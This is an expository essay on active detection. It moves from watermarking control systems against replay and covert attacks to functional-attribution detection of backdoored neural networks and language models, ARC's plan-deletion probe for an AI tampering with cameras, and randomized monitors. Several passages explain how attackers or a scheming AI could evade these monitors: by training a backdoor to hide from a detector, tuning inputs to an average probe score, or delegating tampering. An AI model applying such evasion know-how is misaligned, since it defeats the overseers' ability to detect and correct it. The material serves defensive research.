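Not every plant needs a mark. Liu, Mo and Johansson explain in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, a survey of the field, that the monitor's estimate of the plant's state does not match the recording when a replay begins. On some plants the mismatch grows at every step until the monitor raises an alarm. The mark is meant for plants where the mismatch fades and the alarm rate falls back to the ordinary false-alarm rate.

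The simplest case is a plant without memory, where each reading depends only on the latest command and on fresh noise. Suppose the controller would normally send zero and now sends only the mark $\zeta_k$, which has mean zero and variance $q$. The reading is

$$y_k = \zeta_k + e_k$$

where the noise $e_k$ has variance 1. The monitor knows the mark, so it predicts $\hat y_k = \zeta_k$. The residual is $e_k$, with variance 1, exactly as it would be without a mark. During a replay, the monitor receives a reading from some earlier step $j$ instead, and the residual becomes

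$$r_k = \zeta_j + e_j - \zeta_k$$

The three terms are independent, so their variances add to $q + 1 + q = 1 + 2q$. The old mark contributes $q because the monitor's prediction doesn't include it, and the current mark contributes $q$ because it is missing from the reading. On a plant with memory, each mark also affects later readings, which increases the variance further.

### What the mark costs and how fast it works

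The mark disturbs the plant even when nobody is attacking. If the noise in the example comes from the plant and not from the sensor, the mean squared deviation of the plant rises from 1 to $1+q$. In general, the controller minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared commands, and a mark with covariance $Q$ raises this cost by

$$\text{tr}\big[(V + B^{\top} S B)\,Q\big]$$

Here $V$ is the weight on the commands, $B$ describes how commands move the plant, and $S$ measures the future cost of disturbing the plant. The mark's cost is proportional to its strength.

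The benefit depends on how the monitor uses the mark. A monitor could look only at the size of the residuals, but a replayed residual also contains $-\zeta_k$, and the operator knows $\zeta_k$. The product $r_k\zeta_k$ averages zero on a healthy plant and $-q$ during a replay. *Sequential Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Watermarking* (2018) therefore proposes a CUSUM test that adds up the evidence from the residual and the mark together. When false alarms are rare, the average delay before an alarm is at most inversely proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence of attacked from normal data. For the memoryless plant, the divergence per step is

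$$\text{size alone: } q - \tfrac12\ln(1+2q), \qquad \text{with the mark: } q - \tfrac12\ln(1+q)$$

For a weak mark, these are roughly $q^2$ and $q/2$. The table gives the approximate delay if the operator accepts one false alarm in 10,000 steps. (The calculation is the author's own.)

| Variance of the mark, $q$ | Steps to an alarm, from size alone | Steps to an alarm, using the mark |
|---|---|---|
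| 0.01 | 93,000 | 1,800 |
| 0.1 | 1,040 | 180 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 31 |
| 1 | 20 | 14 |

With one reading per second, a watermark that raises the plant's variance by 1 per cent would expose a replay in about half an hour. Detecting the replay from the size of the residuals alone would take about a day.

Mo, Weerakkody and Sinopoli (2015), in *Physical Authentication of Control Systems*, designed marks that provide the most evidence for a given loss of control performance. The best design puts all the noise into one combination of commands and correlates successive marks at the frequency where the plant's response provides the most evidence relative to that loss. But correlated marks are easier to predict, so the designer has to limit how strongly each one depends on the last.

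Another variant leaves the plant undisturbed. Each sensor passes its readings through a secret filter before sending them, and the control station reverses the filter. As a much simplified example, a sensor might multiply its readings by 3 today and by 2 tomorrow. If an attacker records a reading of 10 today, which is sent as 30, and replays it tomorrow, the station divides 30 by 2 and gets 15. As with a moving-target defence, the operator has to keep changing the secret.

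These designs need an accurate model of the plant, which an operator may not have. Liu, Mo and Johansson describe an algorithm that learns the model while the plant runs and adjusts the watermark accordingly. In a simulation, its test statistic rose clearly during a replay attack. The algorithm assumes that nobody attacks while it is learning, much as a neural network monitor assumes that its trusted set is clean. Most of the evidence in the survey comes from proofs and simulations, and the survey calls for tests on real equipment. Ahmed et al. (2022), in *A practical physical watermarking approach to detect replay attacks*, applied watermarking to a real water distribution system.

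### Attacks that leave the mark in place

The mark shows whether the readings are current, but not whether someone is disturbing the plant. Suppose an attacker adds $a_k$ to the command in the memoryless example, so the true reading becomes $\zeta_k + a_k + e_k$. A covert attacker subtracts $a_k$ and forwards $\zeta_k + e_k$, which leaves a residual of $e_k$. The attacker doesn't need to know the mark, because the true reading already contains it. A zero-dynamics attack also goes undetected, because the attacker leaves the readings alone and they respond to the mark as usual.

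An attacker who replaces the true readings with invented ones is in a weaker position. If they know the plant and the variance of the mark, they can give the invented readings variance $1-q$, so that the residual has its normal variance of 1. A monitor that checks only the size of the residuals would miss this. But the invented readings lack the current mark, so $r_k\zeta_k$ still averages $-q$. If the invented readings are independent of the current mark, the divergence in this example is at least $q/2$ per step. With $q = 0.1$, the operator would detect the attack after about 180 steps.

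This protection lasts only while the marks stay secret. Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli point out in *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems* that earlier designs assumed the attacker would not use live access to the network. An attacker who knows the system and can see some of the current commands and readings can fake data that include the effect of the mark. The paper proposes a more robust mark and detector for this case. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) has the actuators inject private signals to expose sensors that misreport their measurements.

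Rubio-Hernán and colleagues also found that the original scheme fails against a stronger adversary, and they proposed using several watermarks (*Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks*). A watermark may even help an eavesdropper fit a model of the plant, because it varies the controller's usually steady commands.

### Shaking a network's weights

A monitor that reads activations from memory doesn't need a watermark to prove that its readings are genuine. It can still learn from probing, because a single run of the network doesn't directly show what the output depends on. This can be worked out from the weights and the input, but only with further computation, such as running the network again with a disturbance.

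STRIP probes an image classifier by blending a suspect picture with each of 100 ordinary pictures. The classifier's label tends to change from blend to blend if the suspect picture has no backdoor trigger, but a strong trigger keeps the label the same. The probe fails if blending disrupts the trigger, which may be why STRIP did no better than no defence in one test where the trigger was a slight warping of the whole image.

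That test comes from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, in which Keenan, Leckie and Erfani probe the network's weights instead of the input. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, a small change to the weights should improve the network's answers on both or worsen them on both. Their method has four steps.

1. Record the network's answer to every trusted example and to the new input.
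2. Move the weights at random in small steps. At each step, a pull towards good performance on a separate batch of trusted data and a pull back towards the trained weights keep the network from drifting far.
3. After each step, record the loss of every example, which measures how far the network has moved away from its original answer.
4. Calculate how closely the losses of the new input vary with those of the trusted examples.

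With weights $w$, trusted examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$ and a new input $x$, the simplest version of the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\; \ell(x; w)\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and the correlation runs over the random changes to the weights. A low value is suspicious, so the anomaly score is high when this average is low. The following made-up numbers show how three changes to the weights might affect the losses of three pictures that the network labels "airplane".

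| Change to the weights | Trusted airplane | New airplane | Picture with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| B | −0.01 | 0 | −0.05 |
| C | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.04 |

The losses for the new airplane picture correlate at 0.94 with those for the trusted one. For the picture with the trigger, the correlation is zero, although the network gives it the same label.

For classifiers, Keenan and colleagues also average the correlations within each class and use the highest average, because an airplane should resemble trusted airplanes but not necessarily trusted frogs. Another version accounts for how much the losses vary, because they tend to vary more for inputs with a trigger.

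### Sharp and flat directions

The argument for why the method should work starts from how the trusted loss responds to the weights. In some directions, called sharp, a small change to the weights quickly worsens performance on trusted data. In others, called flat, the same change makes hardly any difference. Let $\lambda_i$ be the curvature of the trusted loss in direction $i$, and let $g_i(z)$ be the rate at which the loss of example $z$ changes in that direction. For small changes, the covariance of two losses is approximately

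$$\sum_i \frac{g_i(z)\,g_i(x)}{\beta\lambda_i + \gamma}$$

where the constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull towards good performance and $\gamma$ that of the pull towards the trained weights.

A saboteur who installs a backdoor must preserve ordinary performance, or routine tests would reveal a problem. Keenan and colleagues argue that the backdoor must therefore sit mainly in flat directions, while ordinary answers depend mainly on sharp ones. If the backdoor and ordinary answers shared no directions, every product in the sum would be zero, and so would the correlation.

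In practice they overlap, and the method magnifies some of the overlap because the weights vary most in flat directions. Suppose there is one sharp direction with curvature 9 and one flat direction with curvature 0, and $\beta = \gamma = 1$. If the loss on a trusted example changes at rates of 1 and 0.1 in these directions, and the loss on an input with a trigger changes at rates of 0.1 and 1, the two losses have a correlation of 0.33. The detector can still separate inputs with triggers from clean inputs if the losses on clean inputs correlate more strongly with those on trusted examples.

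Keenan and colleagues checked the argument on a network with about 12,500 weights that recognises digits in small images. It took 208 directions to account for 90 per cent of the squared rates of change for clean images, and 1,605 for images with the trigger. Under simplifying assumptions, a quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to work came to 1.15. This margin is narrow, and they warn that larger networks may behave differently. They also say the approximation is not strictly valid for real neural networks, and treat it as an intuition.

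The argument concerns mechanisms that somebody has added without disturbing the rest of the network. It gives much less reason to expect an alarm when misbehaviour uses the same mechanisms as good behaviour, because the losses on good and bad cases might then rise and fall together. This could happen in a scheming network if the same planning process produced both its honest and its dishonest answers, which is Matolcsi's objection in another form.

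### How well the method detects backdoors

Keenan and colleagues tested image classifiers on 25 combinations of a dataset and a backdoor attack. They used a defence rating that rewards a fall in the attack's success rate and penalises a loss of accuracy on clean images:

$$\frac{(\text{fall in attack success}) - (\text{loss of clean accuracy}) + 1}{2}$$

Negative changes count as zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that stops an always-successful attack without reducing accuracy scores 1. When attackers had altered 5 per cent of the training data, the best version that judges inputs as they arrive averaged 0.928, compared with 0.833 for STRIP, the best existing defence. A version that waits for all the test inputs and compares them with one another reached 0.972.

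For the methods that score individual inputs, these ratings use the alarm threshold that turned out best for each case, but an operator has to choose one without knowing which inputs are bad. The method's advantage also shrank when attackers had altered only 0.1 per cent of the training data. It then averaged 0.63, against 0.59 for the best alternative, although the rating can't rise far above 0.5 if the backdoor rarely works.

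In the language-model tests, a backdoor made Gemma 2-2B, a small open model, reply with a fixed hostile sentence. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), as for Johnston and colleagues' detectors, where 0.5 is chance. All four alternatives use activations.

| What sets off the backdoor | Functional attribution | Range of the four alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| A marker in the prompt, after full training | 1.000 | 0.943 to 0.972 |
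| A biography that describes a software engineer | 0.982 | 0.454 to 0.761 |
| A marker, in a model trained to hide from a detector | 1.000 | 0.365 to 0.910 |

The second backdoor requires the model to infer the user's job from the text. Functional attribution scored between 0.987 and 0.992 on the larger Llama 3.1 8B with a marker as the trigger.

Functional attribution's perfect score on the hidden backdoor shows that hiding a backdoor from one kind of monitor need not hide it from a very different kind. The training penalised the model for looking unusual to one detector, based on the Mahalanobis distance in eight of the model's layers. That detector scored 0.660, but another activation-based detector, which the training had not targeted, still scored 0.910. Keenan and colleagues report no attack aimed at functional attribution. In the lay summary of *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional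 Attribution*, they write that it avoids "assumptions attackers can game", but only an attack on the method could test that claim.

The method tolerated some mistakes in the trusted set. On one image model, when 5 per cent of the trusted images carried the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the simple average of correlations and from 0.997 to 0.878 for the version that uses the best-matching class. Contamination with a different trigger made almost no difference.

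In a smaller experiment, adversarial images and unfamiliar kinds of images each clustered separately from clean inputs. This is preliminary evidence that the method can detect more than backdoors, but it also suggests that novelty alone can raise the score. The method was competitive with specialised ones on a standard benchmark for unfamiliar images. It is unclear whether it would flag harmless novelty, such as the unfamiliar drill in Matolcsi's example.

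Functional attribution is also slow. On Gemma 2-2B it took about 12 seconds per example, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors, and on Llama 3.1 8B it took 26 seconds. On the image models it took 0.12 seconds, or about 0.015 with fewer changes to the weights. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster monitor with a low threshold on every input and using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags. If the faster monitor flagged 5 per cent of inputs, the average time on Gemma would be about 0.7 seconds. But functional attribution would then never be run on an input that evaded the faster monitor.

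### Deleting parts of a plan

ARC has considered a probe that changes the actions an AI proposes, rather than the input's appearance or the weights. It relies on the tendency of half-finished tampering to make sensors disagree.

Suppose an AI proposes a plan to protect a diamond in a vault, and a second network predicts what two cameras will show if the plan is carried out. If the plan is honest, deleting the step "lock the door" may lead to a theft, but both cameras will then show an empty vault. If the plan is to steal the diamond and feed a false picture to each camera, deleting the step that feeds one of those pictures leaves one camera showing a diamond and the other showing none. The monitor would look for a set of deletions that makes the two cameras disagree. The deletions are made only in the prediction, so they don't put the real vault at risk.

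Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever and might work in some cases, but he has four doubts.

- **Nobody knows how to do it in general.** If the plan were in English, one could simply delete sentences. But the AI may express its plan in an internal code that people can't read. Matolcsi expects that crude deletions would still reveal something, and he supports research on adding noise to a model's activations to see whether signs of deception appear. He doesn't see why any of this needs the explanations that ARC is trying to build.

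- **There are too many combinations.** A plan with 30 steps has about a billion subsets. Matolcsi isn't very worried about this, because an efficient search may be enough. A rough calculation supports him. If tampering takes one step per camera and the monitor keeps each step with probability one half, exactly one false picture survives half the time, so ten random trials would miss the tampering only about once in a thousand cases. If each camera takes five steps that all have to survive, the chance per trial falls to 6 per cent, and about 50 trials are needed for a 95 per cent chance of success.

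- **The AI may delegate the tampering.** It could hire people or build another AI to deal with both cameras. Deleting the step that hires them would stop all the tampering at once, so the cameras would still agree. One could try deleting parts of the explanation instead, such as "the hired people will tamper with the second camera". But the explanation of an honest plan also contains facts such as "gravity is constant", and Matolcsi has no idea whether deleting one of those would make the predicted pictures contradict each other.

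- **A robber may be tampering too.** An honest AI might defend both cameras against the robber. If the monitor deletes the defence of one camera, the robber succeeds there and the cameras disagree, so the monitor flags an honest plan. ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution yet.

The last two doubts are that tampering arranged through a single step would pass the test, and that an honest defence made of separate steps could fail it. Searching more subsets would not fix either problem.

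### Probing again and again

An operator can't return a plant to an earlier moment and test it again, so each watermark tests one moment, and each further test disturbs the plant a little more. Evidence accumulates only if the attack continues. With a neural network, the operator can save the input and run the network on it a thousand times with fresh randomness, which adds only computation and delay. Even after an AI agent has sent an email, its operator can rerun the computation that produced it.

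Repeating the probe reduces noise in the score. Suppose an attacker's input scores 0.8 on average and ordinary inputs score 0.2 on average, but random error in each probe has a standard deviation of 0.4.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Attacker's input | Ordinary input |
|---|---|---|
| One probe scores above 1 | 31% | 2% |
| The average of 25 probes is above 1 | 0.6% | Almost never |
| The average of 25 probes is above 0.5 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.01% |

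If the operator averaged repeated probes but kept the old threshold, the attacker would benefit, because they would no longer risk being caught by one unlucky probe. But averaging also makes false alarms so rare that the operator can set a much stricter threshold. The gain would be smaller in real use, because ordinary inputs differ from one another in ways that repetition cannot average out.

An attacker who knows the new rule can aim for an average score of 0.3, and the 25 probes would then raise an alarm only 0.6 per cent of the time. The attacker cannot predict any single probe but doesn't need to, because the average depends only on the input, the weights and the trusted set. Functional attribution has this property. Its results stabilise after about 250 random changes to the weights, and with many more the score approaches a fixed number. The earlier algebra of hidden directions applies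 to that number as to any other score.

A watermark can resist this kind of preparation because the operator compares each reading with the particular random value that preceded it. An attacker who invents readings to match the watermark's average, which is zero, still doesn't know those values, and knowing their statistics doesn't help much. Network probes usually use randomness to estimate an average, whereas a watermark relies on keeping its random values secret.

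A network's operator does have one advantage in timing, because the input is fixed before the operator draws the probes. An attacker on a plant may observe how the readings respond to a mark and adjust the forgery, but an attacker on a network needs an input that evades nearly all the probes the operator might draw. As with running several monitors at once, more probes help only if the same input doesn't evade them all.

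The evidence on randomised detectors under attack is limited but discouraging. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors, including one that switched off random parts of the network and measured how much the network's answers varied. That detector was the hardest of the ten to evade.
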